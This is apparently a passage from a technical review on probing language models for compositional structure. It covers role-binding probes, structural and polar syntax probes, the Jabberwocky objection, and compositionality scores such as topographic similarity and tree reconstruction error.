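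A list of active words such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat" might not record who treated whom. To test this, Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes on the crossed sentence families described in the previous section. They gave the probes the whole vector, its J-space part (built from 16 J-lens vectors), the remainder, or the vector's projection onto a random 16-dimensional subspace. The random subspace shows how well a probe can do with only 16 dimensions. The ranges in the table cover the three models, and chance is 50%.

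| Part of the vector | Last token, familiar noun pairs | Last token, new noun pairs | Noun's own token, new noun pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 97.5–98.9% | 28.3% | 59.4–64.4% |
| Remainder | 94.9–98.4% | 28.1% | 60.3–62.6% |
| Random subspace | 58.9–64.3% | below chance | 57.5–71.3% |
| J-space | 57.3–58.7% | 32.0% | 51.0–52.4% |

With familiar pairs, the probe scores lower on the J-space part than on the random subspace in every model, and removing the J-space part hardly affects the probe. The comparison isn't exact, because the 16 J-lens vectors change from sentence to sentence while the random subspace stays the same. More powerful probes didn't raise the J-space score above that of the random subspace. The result fits a statement by Anthropic, whose Claude models Gurnee and colleagues studied, that the J-space isn't involved in using correct grammar, since working out the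 agent of a passive sentence is largely a matter of grammar.

Dawlah and colleagues then tried to change the roles. For each noun, they found the direction in which a small change to its vector most favours it over the other noun as the answer to "Who treated someone?". They then edited the vector by adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction. In their example family, the log-odds of "doctor" average 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. An edit that acts on the role should shrink this gap, because it has little to change in sentences where the doctor already has that role, whereas an edit that merely makes "doctor" a more likely answer raises both averages equally and leaves the gap the same. Their binding score is the average reduction in the gap over edits in both directions.

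On Gemma-3-12B, the edits moved the answer's log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, compared with −0.01 for a random direction. But the binding score did not exceed the controls in any model. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest edit scored −0.181, so the gap grew slightly. A direction fitted to a noun absent from the sentence, such as "chef", scored −0.216.

The direction could still matter for binding, because the steering edits may have been too weak to reveal an effect. The editing method failed a strength check in which Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the J-lens vectors of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The exchange raised the new noun's probability as the answer by at most 0.0048, below the 0.05 they had required. Gurnee and colleagues got the new noun into the top five answers in 88% of such exchanges, but they edited every token position, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited one token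 in one layer.

A third experiment removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the vector. To isolate damage to binding, Dawlah and colleagues computed

deficit = share of the role margin lost − share of the recall margin lost.

A margin is the model's average log-odds in favour of the right answer. In the recall task, the model must pick the participant who fits a professional description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the subspace at the noun's token produced a deficit of 0.275 and cut accuracy on roles from 99.0% to 74.0%, while removing a random subspace produced a deficit of only 0.006. Qwen showed almost no deficit. Gemma-3-12B showed a deficit of 0.273, but removing a random subspace also produced one of 0.101 and recall got worse too, so the damage may not have been specific to binding.

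Binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT therefore depends on the J-space part of the noun's vector. That part could contain something about the noun that later layers need to connect it with its role, rather than the role itself. This would fit the J-space probe's 51.0% on new pairs.

### What the role probe has found

The probe could score 98.9% on familiar pairs without finding a general rule for roles. Three noun pairs, four constructions and four combinations of role and position give only 48 kinds of sentence, with 50 examples of each. If sentences of the same kind have similar vectors, they form 48 clusters. Each of Qwen's vectors has 5,120 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to usually learn any labels for those clusters, even labels that follow no rule. A suitable control task would give each kind of sentence a random role. If the probe learned these labels equally well, the 98.9% would show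 only that the vectors distinguish the 48 kinds of sentence.

The failure on new pairs is equally hard to interpret, because even a perfect TPR could produce it. Suppose that the last token's vector contains doctor ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient in one sentence and nurse ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ patient in another. The difference is

(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient).

A probe trained to detect when the doctor is the agent will put its weights along this direction. Now test it on a driver and a passenger. The dot product of a ⊗ b and c ⊗ d is (a · c)(b · d), so exchanging the driver and the passenger changes the probe's output by

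(doctor − nurse) · (driver − passenger) × ‖agent − patient‖²,

where ‖agent − patient‖² is the squared length of the difference between the role vectors. The result depends on the nouns even though the roles have the same vectors in both pairs. If the two noun differences point in similar directions, the probe transfers. If they are at right angles, it can't distinguish the roles at all, and if they point in opposite directions, its answers are reversed.

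Reversed answers would give scores below chance, but they probably do not fully explain the 28.3%. With three pairs, each noun difference would have to point away from the other two combined. That is possible, but the J-space probes scored 32.0% on all three models, and networks from two developers are unlikely to have such similar geometry by coincidence. The sentences or their labels are a more likely cause. Because these scores are below chance for every part of the vector, Dawlah and colleagues treat the scores on familiar pairs as their main result.

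At the noun's own token, the vector might contain only doctor ⊗ agent. A probe trained on other nouns would then respond in proportion to the dot product of the vector for "doctor" with that of a typical training noun. Vectors for words that refer to people presumably have much in common, so the dot product is likely to be positive and the probe should transfer. At the last token, subtracting one noun's vector from the other's removes what they share. The same TPR could therefore allow transfer at the noun and prevent it at the end of the sentence.

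The whole vector's scores at the noun's own token are better than they look, because the ceiling there is 75%. If the probe guesses on first nouns, it must be right on about 69–79% of second nouns. For Qwen, the random subspace scored 71.3% and the whole vector only 59.4%, although the whole vector contains everything in that subspace. The probe on the whole vector had evidently fitted details of its training nouns, so its score underestimates the role information in the vector.

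A probe could score at ceiling even if the network had no abstract notion of agent. In the active and passive sentences, clefts and relative clauses, the second noun is the patient if it directly follows the verb and "the", as in "treated the doctor", and the agent if it follows "by the" or "who the". A vector that recorded the preceding words would therefore be enough to identify the noun's role. The network wouldn't need a tensor product either. At the noun's token, the sum of a noun vector and a role vector would also work, because no second noun competes for the role.

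Testing on new nouns and new constructions at once would make the local rule less likely to succeed. Dawlah and colleagues left only noun pairs out of training, and Denning and colleagues left out only constructions.

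## Recovering syntax trees from word vectors

A role probe classifies one noun at a time, while another kind of probe tries to recover the syntax of the whole sentence. Linguists often draw syntax as a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on. The main verb is usually at the root. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence, but the tree links "was" to "chef", and the path from "was" to "store" takes four steps, through "chef", "went" and "to".

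The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them in the syntax tree. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree's links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether these distances can be read from a network's word vectors.

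### The structural probe

Let hᵢ be the target network's vector for word i at some layer, and d(i, j) the tree distance between words i and j. The structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, for which

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j).

The left side is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after B has transformed them. Training looks for the B that minimises

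Σ (1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|.

The outer sum runs over sentences, and the inner sum runs over pairs of words in each sentence. Dividing by n², where n is the number of words in the sentence, keeps long sentences from dominating the total. The network never receives any trees.

A minimum spanning tree algorithm then uses the predicted distances to link the words. It joins the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until every word is connected.

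Suppose that B maps the words of "cats chase dogs" to these points:

- chase = (0, 0)
- cats = (1, 0)
- dogs = (0, 1)

The squared distance is 1 between "chase" and "cats", 1 between "chase" and "dogs", and 1² + 1² = 2 between "cats" and "dogs". These squared distances equal the tree distances, and the spanning tree links each noun to the verb.

Without the square, the distance between the nouns would be √2, about 1.41, instead of 2. Three words could still fit if they lay on a straight line with "chase" in the middle. But in "cats often chase dogs", the verb has three neighbours, each one step from it and two steps from the others. Only one point lies directly opposite "cats", so "often" and "dogs" would both have to occupy it, making the distance between them 0 instead of 2. With squared distances, "often" can go on a third axis, at (0, 0, 1). The same method works for every tree. Each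 link gets its own axis, and each word gets a 1 on the axis for every link between it and the root. Two words then differ on exactly the axes for the links on the path between them, so their squared distance is the length of that path. Hewitt and Manning found that squaring worked better in practice but left the reason open, and this geometry offers one.

It also explains how vectors can encode depth, the number of steps from a word to the root. In the example, the squared length of the vector is 0 for "chase" and 1 for each noun. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe is a second matrix, trained so that squared lengths match depths. These depths give each link a direction, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

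Reversing the sentence gives "dogs chase cats", where both nouns are again one step from the verb, two steps from each other, and at depth 1. The targets are the same for both sentences, so even perfect structural and depth probes would predict the same distances and depths for both. Their predictions would show that "cats" depends on "chase", but not whether the cats are chasing or being chased.

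### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, two networks from 2018, on syntactically annotated newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. The main measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contains.

| Input to the probe | Links found (UUAS) | Roots found |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
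| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, mixed by an untrained layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Linking each word to the next finds almost half the links in the syntax trees, and the whole tree for "cats chase dogs". The untrained layer, which resembles the randomised ELMo of Tenney and colleagues, is the fairer baseline, and BERT-large beats it by 22.7 points. The relevant part of the vectors is also small, since giving B more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024.

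### Adding the type and direction of each link

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) made the same point about "The cat chases the mouse" and its reverse in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. To solve the problem, their polar probe uses the direction from one word's point to the other's as well as the distance between them. In the example, the step from "chase" to "cats" is (1, 0) and the step from "chase" to "dogs" is (0, 1). If the step from a verb to its subject is always (1, 0) and the step to its object is always (0, 1), then in the reversed sentence the step to "dogs" must be (1, 0) and the step to "cats" must be (0, 1). The direction therefore identifies the subject even though the distances are the same in both sentences.

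To find such a space, Diego-Simón and colleagues added a second term to the loss. For each pair of links, this term compares the cosine of the angle between their directions with a target of 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. They then averaged the links of each type to get a prototype direction. The probe assigns a new link to the type whose prototype is most nearly parallel to it, and the sign of the cosine between the link and that prototype shows which word is the head.

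The two terms of the loss can't both reach zero, because exact tree distances require all the links in a sentence to be at right angles, while the new term requires links of the same type to be parallel. In "the cats chase the dogs", each "the" is offset from its noun by the same vector, so the squared distance between the two articles is 2, although their tree distance is 4. The spanning tree is still correct, because every true link has length 1 and every other pair is farther apart. But in "big black dogs", both adjectives would land on the same point, so the spanning tree would wrongly link them to each other.

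In practice the compromise costs little. On web text, the polar probe found about as many links as the structural probe, and it was much better at recognizing their types. The measure for types was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that two links of the same type have more similar directions than two links of different types:

| Vectors | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| No probe, raw vectors | 80% |
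| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained language model | 50% |

The share of links with the right words, direction and type was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. *Sort by Structure* (2022) describes DepProbe, an earlier linear probe for labelled trees that uses one matrix for the links and another for their labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the polar probe performs about as well with a simpler design.

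Raw vectors reach 80% even though nobody trained them to separate types of link. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters, so the step from an article's cluster to a noun's cluster has a typical direction, whatever the sentence. Word class can't separate subjects from objects, because both links usually join a noun to a verb. An average over all link types is therefore weak evidence of whether the vectors make this distinction, which matters most for who did what to whom.

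### How the tree builds up over layers

*Derivational Probing* (2025) asks in which order the layers of a network make the parts of a tree recoverable. It separates the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside a phrase, such as those within "the film" or "positive reviews". For each layer ℓ, a structural probe receives a weighted average of the vectors from layer 0 up to ℓ. If S(ℓ) is its score on one part of the tree and L is the last layer, the expected layer for that part is

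Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0)).

The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improves the score. If the score rises by 20 points at layer 2, by 10 points at layer 5 and nowhere else, the expected layer is (20 × 2 + 10 × 5)/30 = 3.

On single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, phrases in BERT had a lower expected layer than links to the main verb, so the tree seems to form from the bottom up. In GPT-2, both emerged at about the same layers. The study also relates this timing to errors in subject–verb agreement on sentences such as "The senators behind the architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base tended to fail when the links to the verb formed early, and BERT-large when they formed late. But the two networks made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences, too few to support the conclusion that there is a best time to form these links.

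### Where the probe goes wrong

An average over ordinary text can hide systematic errors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that both probes tend to link words that are close together. Separating a subject from its verb by three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and to miss the link between "by" and "cat". The error was somewhat less common with BERT-large, whose vectors draw on words to both the left and the right. The probe may have learned this preference because most links in the training text join neighbouring words, but the language models may also encode such sentences badly.

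Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each type of link separately on five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. The probe recovered objects better than subjects, and did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency didn't explain the differences, but how far apart the linked words usually are and how varied the heads are predicted most of them. A subject's head is its verb, so a wide variety of verbs makes the subject link harder to recover. This variety wouldn't matter if the network represented the relation completely independently of the words, so the result is evidence against a single subject code that works equally well for all verbs.

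Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, extended the method to 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared the distance between the second subject and its verb in questions such as:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In Chen and Chin's analysis, the two words are one step apart in all three trees. Yet in every model, at most layers, the probe's distance between them was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third. They explain this with phases, which in Chomsky's later theory of syntax are the units of a sentence that are completed one at a time. "He" and "ate" are in the same phase, while "him" and "eat" are not.

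A simpler explanation is possible. "To" separates "him" from "eat" in the second question, and probes are sensitive to such gaps. As for the third, some analyses attach "him" to "expect" or "see", which puts it two steps from "eat", whereas "he" can only be the subject of "ate". If the probe's training trees followed such an analysis, they would already contain the difference. Chen and Chin checked their distances with an automatic parser, but that doesn't show how the training trees treat these verbs. They also changed the main verb's vector while keeping the other words' vectors fixed, which is evidence against the explanation based on "to" but not the one based on attachment.

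*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), as Chen and Chin summarise it, found across 32 models that a structural probe's accuracy doesn't predict how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair. However, *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports that adding syntactic information to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B raised both their UUAS, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and their scores on tests of grammaticality.

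### The Jabberwocky objection

Word meanings can reveal links as well as roles, since "chef" and "onion" both go naturally with "chopped" in any order. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by writing Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary English test sentences with made-up words of the same part of speech and inflection, wherever a matching one was available. Each new sentence keeps the tree of the original. They trained probes only on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. A probe that relied purely on syntax should do equally well on both.

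The vectors came from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The two probes were the structural probe and the perceptron probe, which computes distances in the same way but is trained to produce correct spanning trees instead of correct distances. On nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. It still beat every baseline, and for BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than the baseline whose word vectors record only a word's identity and position.

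Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between true and predicted distances. Their baseline ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

So the probes depend partly on word meaning, and high scores on ordinary text overstate how much syntax they detect. This doesn't show that the networks lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell explicitly don't claim that it does. A probe trained on ordinary text can rely on useful clues from meaning even if the vectors also contain purely syntactic ones. Training it on nonsense would separate the two kinds of clue, but the researchers had too few made-up words to do so. The networks may also handle nonsense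 words poorly. People use the meanings of familiar words to work out a sentence's structure, and a network that does the same will produce worse vectors for nonsense sentences.

Later results answer the objection only in part. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy barely depends on how predictable the linked words are, and they expect probes to cope better with nonsense than with long or deeply nested links. But an unpredictable word still has a meaning and a familiar part of speech, so this is weaker evidence than a Jabberwocky test. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. This model could learn which words occur together but little about their order, and none of their results reappeared. Co-occurrence therefore doesn't explain the pattern they found across types of link.

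Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also object that unlabelled trees are too easy to guess. Five words can form only 125 of them, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 possible labels raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. The polar probe faces this harder task, so lucky guessing is less likely to explain its scores. However, the objection that a probe may rely on meaning applies equally to the polar probe, because its test sentences consist of real words.

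### Linear and non-linear probes

Several researchers have asked whether requiring B to be linear is too restrictive. White and colleagues (2021) and Eisape and colleagues (2022) built non-linear versions of the probe. Chen and colleagues (2021) measured distances in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) wrote that if language models encode syntax along a curved surface, any linear probe will distort it, which may cause some of the probe's errors.

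Hewitt and Manning accepted from the start that a deep network would almost certainly recover more links than their probe. They kept the probe linear to test the strict claim that a single measure of distance on the vector space matches tree distance for all pairs of words. A more flexible probe would test a vaguer claim, and its success might depend more on what the probe had learned than on how the target network arranges its vectors. Control tasks address this problem. Linear probes are also a sensible first test for role–filler structure because the TPR formula predicts that a linear operation can recover each filler. A property that only a non-linear probe can find is therefore not evidence for that formula, but it is not evidence against other kinds of structure either.

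### From positions in a tree to roles

An ideal polar space would contain something very like roles. Each word's position relative to the main verb would be the sum of the directions for the links between them. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the position of "clever" would be the subject direction plus the adjective direction. This sum corresponds to the word's syntactic path, which is one of the role schemes that McCoy and colleagues use. The sum doesn't depend on the word itself, so "doctor" and "lawyer" would have the same position whenever either was the subject of the main verb. These roles are grammatical, however, so finding the agent of a passive sentence takes a further step.

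If B keeps the role and discards the filler, the filler's identity must be encoded elsewhere in the word's vector. The simplest code with this property adds a filler vector to a role vector. Such a sum would also have been enough for the role probes to succeed at the noun's own token.

This can't be quite right for models that process text from left to right, such as Llama-2 and Mistral. Their vector for a noun at the start of a sentence is the same whether an active or a passive verb follows, so only the verb's vector can change to make the difference between the two point in the right direction. The first noun's role is then represented only by the relation between the two vectors. BERT doesn't have this restriction, which may be one reason it scores highest with the polar probe.

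The sum also fails as soon as several words have to share one vector. Adding up the word vectors of "cats chase dogs" gives

(cats + subject) + (dogs + object) + (chase + verb),

which is equal to the total for "dogs chase cats". A network could therefore have a perfect tree in its word vectors and still lose track of who chases whom when it gathers the sentence into the vector of the full stop. Distances between separate word vectors give no information about whether the network binds fillers to roles within that one.

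## Scoring compositionality with topographic similarity and tree reconstruction error

The structural probe compares distances in a syntax tree with distances between the word vectors of one sentence. Topographic similarity compares distances between whole inputs with distances between their representations. If a network's vectors reflect the parts of its inputs, two inputs that share most of their parts should get similar vectors. To measure how far this is true, the experimenter calculates both distances for every pair of inputs, then the correlation between the two sets of distances. The maximum score is 1, and a code that assigns representations at random scores about 0.

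The idea behind topographic similarity comes from research on how languages evolve. Smith, Kirby and Brighton, in *Iterated Learning* (2003), described a compositional language as one that maps neighbouring meanings to neighbouring signals. For example, "John walked" and "Mary walked" share a word and part of their meaning. A holistic language gives each meaning an unrelated signal. Brighton and Kirby, in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006), simulated a chain of learners, with meanings as points in one square and signals as points in another. Each learner saw a sample of its predecessor's pairs and worked out signals for new meanings from the three nearest examples. The first pairing was random, but after about 90 generations nearby meanings generally had nearby signals, an outcome that the learning rule favours. Later researchers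 cite this paper for the topographic similarity score, although Brighton and Kirby showed the result with pictures and calculated no correlation. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), Lazaridou and colleagues reintroduced the score in 2018 to study emergent languages, the codes that neural networks invent when they have to communicate.

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a score that makes the parts explicit, the tree reconstruction error (TRE). It requires a derivation for each input, which is a tree showing how basic parts make up the whole, such as ⟨blue, triangle⟩. The experimenter also chooses a composition function, which turns two vectors into one, and a distance δ between vectors. An optimiser then looks for one vector per basic part, so that the composed vectors come as close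 as possible to the network's own. If the composition function is addition, the prediction for a blue triangle is the vector for "blue" plus the vector for "triangle". The TRE is the average distance that remains:

TRE = average over inputs x of δ(f(x), f̂(d)),

where f(x) is the network's vector for x and f̂(d) is the vector composed from x's derivation d. The tensor product representation is one possible choice of composition function.

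Both scores depend on what the researcher specifies in advance, so neither can reveal structure on its own. Topographic similarity requires a distance between inputs and a distance between representations. TRE requires only the second distance, but it also requires the derivations and the composition function. The two scores are related. Andreas proved that, for suitable distances, a low TRE prevents two representations from being much farther apart than their derivations, but they can still be much closer. For example, a code that represents sums by their values has a TRE of 0 under addition, but it gives 1 + 4 and 3 + 2 the same representation even though they have no number in common.

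### Two codes for four objects

Suppose four objects differ in two binary attributes, a for colour and b for shape. One code represents each object as (a, b). Another represents it as (a XOR b, b), where a XOR b is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal. The second code maps the objects 00, 01, 10 and 11 to 00, 11, 10 and 01. It loses no information, because b is the second number and a is the XOR of the two.

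The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places in which they differ. For the six pairs of objects, the distances are:

| Pair of objects | Between the objects | In the code (a, b) | In the code (a XOR b, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

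The code (a, b) reproduces the distances exactly, so its topographic similarity is 1. For the XOR code, both columns have a mean of 4/3. The products of their deviations from the mean add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3. The correlation is therefore (−2/3)/(4/3) = −0.5.

For TRE, let the composition function be addition and let δ be the squared distance. The code (a, b) has an error of 0 if we use the vectors (1, 0) for a = 1, (0, 1) for b = 1, and (0, 0) for the two zero values. In the XOR code, addition again fits the second number exactly. The first number is 0, 1, 1, 0 for the four objects and can't be predicted from a alone or b alone, so the best additive prediction is 0.5 for every object. Each object therefore has a squared error of 0.25, and so the average error is also 0.25.

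Each attribute always makes the same contribution in the first code, but not in the XOR code. Changing b from 0 to 1 in the first code adds (0, 1), whatever the colour. In the XOR code, it adds (1, 1) if a is 0 and (−1, 1) if a is 1. A sufficiently flexible probe could read both attributes from either code without error, but a linear probe for a would get at most three of the four objects right in the XOR code.

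Both measures also depend on the experimenter's choices: topographic similarity on how the objects are described, and tree reconstruction error on the composition function. If we describe the same objects by b and c = a XOR b, the XOR code has a topographic similarity of 1 and the code (a, b) has one of −0.5. If the composition function is XOR, applied to each position separately, the XOR code has a tree reconstruction error of 0. The vector for a = 1 is then (1, 0), the vector for b = 1 is (1, 1), and combining them gives (0, 1), which is the code for the object 11.

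### What Andreas found

Andreas first tracked TRE during training. A network received two images of digits that shared a visual concept, such as an 8 on a black background, and had to predict whether a third image also fitted the concept. Its accuracy averaged 75.2% over ten runs, and 100% was impossible because two examples don't fully determine a concept. Andreas used addition as the composition function, with one vector for each attribute. TRE and the mutual information between the images and the network's vectors rose together and later fell together, with a correlation of 0.70 (0.71 in the second half of training). Andreas took this as consistent with the hypothesis that networks compress their representations late in training, and that this makes the representations compositional. But TRE was also low at the start, when the vectors hardly distinguished the inputs, so a falling TRE can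 mean either that the vectors are better organised or that they merely carry less information.

The next experiment compared TRE with human judgements. Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of newspaper text, again with addition as the composition function. People had rated noun compounds from 0 to 5 for how well the words explain the meaning, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. Phrases with a lower TRE tended to have higher ratings, but the rank correlation was only −0.34. The extremes look sensible, with "application form" and "polo shirt" among the lowest errors and "lip service" and "nest egg" among the highest.

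To study generalisation, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. The speaker received two objects with two attributes each and sent a string of characters, from which the listener had to reconstruct both objects. A third of the possible combinations never occurred in training. The composition function was Aθ + Bθ′, with matrices A and B learned along with the part vectors, so the same part could affect the message differently depending on its place in the tree. Plain addition would have lost the information about which colour goes with which shape.

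Languages with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between their rewards on familiar and new combinations (r = 0.50), but they also earned lower rewards overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward). Many of them were trivial, for example because the speaker always sent the same message, which a compositional formula can reproduce perfectly. When Andreas kept only the runs with a reward above 0.5 on new combinations, TRE still correlated with both the gap (r = 0.6) and the reward (r = 0.38). A low TRE was not necessary for generalisation. One language with a TRE of 4.30 earned 0.61 on new combinations, while another with a TRE of 2.96 earned 0.59.

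A raw TRE is also hard to compare across networks, since doubling every vector quadruples the squared error without changing the structure. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the TRE by the TRE for randomly assigned attributes. Like a control task for a probe, this corrects for representations that are easy to decompose under any description. A constant code also no longer gets a perfect score, because both errors are 0 and the ratio is undefined.

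### Codes that generalise without a high score

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, examined the link between compositionality and generalisation on a larger scale. A sender network saw an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and sent a fixed-length message. A receiver had to reconstruct every attribute from the message. The networks trained on 90% of the attribute combinations and were then tested on the other 10%. They analysed only runs with a training accuracy above 99.9%, which excludes the trivial languages that complicated Andreas's result.

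They measured topographic similarity with the rank correlation between the number of differing attribute values and the edit distance between messages, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one message into the other. They added two scores of their own. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message gives information about only one attribute:

average over positions of (I₁ − I₂)/H.

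I₁ and I₂ are the mutual information between the symbol in that position and the two attributes it is most informative about, and H is the symbol's entropy. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement computes the same score using each symbol's count, regardless of position.

Whether a language generalised depended mainly on the number of possible objects, which correlated with accuracy on new combinations (ρ = 0.86). Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant correlation between this accuracy and at least one of the scores, about as many as chance would produce with three tests per setting at a threshold of 0.01. However, the tests would have missed a moderate correlation, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation must reach about 0.8 to be significant.

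The spread of scores among successful languages is more convincing. With two attributes of 100 values each, languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had these scores:

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.03 | 0.40 |

One of these languages had a positional score of 0.70 and was partly readable. The third symbol alone identified the first attribute 89% of the time, the second symbol identified the second attribute 68% of the time, and the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities. Another language generalised just as well with a positional score of 0.05. In that language, scrambling any one symbol across messages left at most 31% of either attribute's values recoverable.

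Of the languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90% exceeded 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% of those with a topographic similarity above 0.5. These percentages pool settings of very different sizes, and networks in the small ones often failed to generalise at all, so the settings may explain part of the difference. Still, high topographic similarity doesn't reliably indicate that a language will generalise. *Emergent Communication* (2022) likewise found that topographic similarity doesn't rise with generalisation when networks communicate about images.

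Low scores can also result from how the measure works. Chaabouni and colleagues constructed a small language in which the first two symbols encode one attribute and the third encodes the other. The language is completely regular, and an additive formula would reproduce it without error, but its topographic similarity is only 0.82 because changing the first attribute sometimes alters one symbol and sometimes two. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) raises the related objection that synonyms and free word order in natural language give similar meanings dissimilar signals, which lowers the score of a language that may be fully compositional.

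The scores did predict how easily another network could learn a language. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders from successful runs and trained new receivers from scratch. For receivers of the original design, topographic similarity correlated at 0.87 with learning speed and at 0.79 with accuracy on new combinations. For a receiver of a different design, the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.48. The later layers of a target network, however, have trained together with the earlier ones and may handle an entangled code well, so a low score does not prove that the network fails to combine parts.

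### When the composition function is too free

Andreas himself pointed out a serious weakness of TRE. If every input has its own derivation, some composition function always gives an error of 0, so every code counts as compositional. The function can be a table of the network's outputs, in which combining "blue" and "triangle" gives whatever vector the network assigns to blue triangles, and likewise for every other combination.

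He responds by restricting the function before looking at the data. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) describes the two usual options, a fixed operation such as addition and a learned linear transformation. With this restriction, a high error can mean either that the code isn't compositional or that it combines its parts with a different function. The XOR code, for example, fails under addition but succeeds under XOR. Testing on unseen combinations gives further protection, as it does for a role–filler fit. For the XOR code, addition predicts object 11 from the other three as (1, 0) + (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1), but the true code is (0, 1).

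Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, allow any function but charge for its length. Their measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The program they consider writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector, translates the sentences into vectors with a function f, and corrects the remaining errors. If S is the number of bits for the sentences, F for the function and E for the corrections, the compositionality of the whole set of vectors is

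C = (S + F + E)/(F + E).

Suppose that the sentences take 900 bits. A simple rule of 100 bits that leaves no errors gives C = 1000/100 = 10, while a table of 900 bits gives C = 1800/900 = 2. With 10 symbols and sentences of length 4, a table needs 10⁴ = 10,000 entries, but a function that gives each symbol a vector and joins the vectors needs only 10. The speaker who always sends the same message scores close to the minimum of C = 1, because constant vectors need almost no sentences and S is therefore close to 0.

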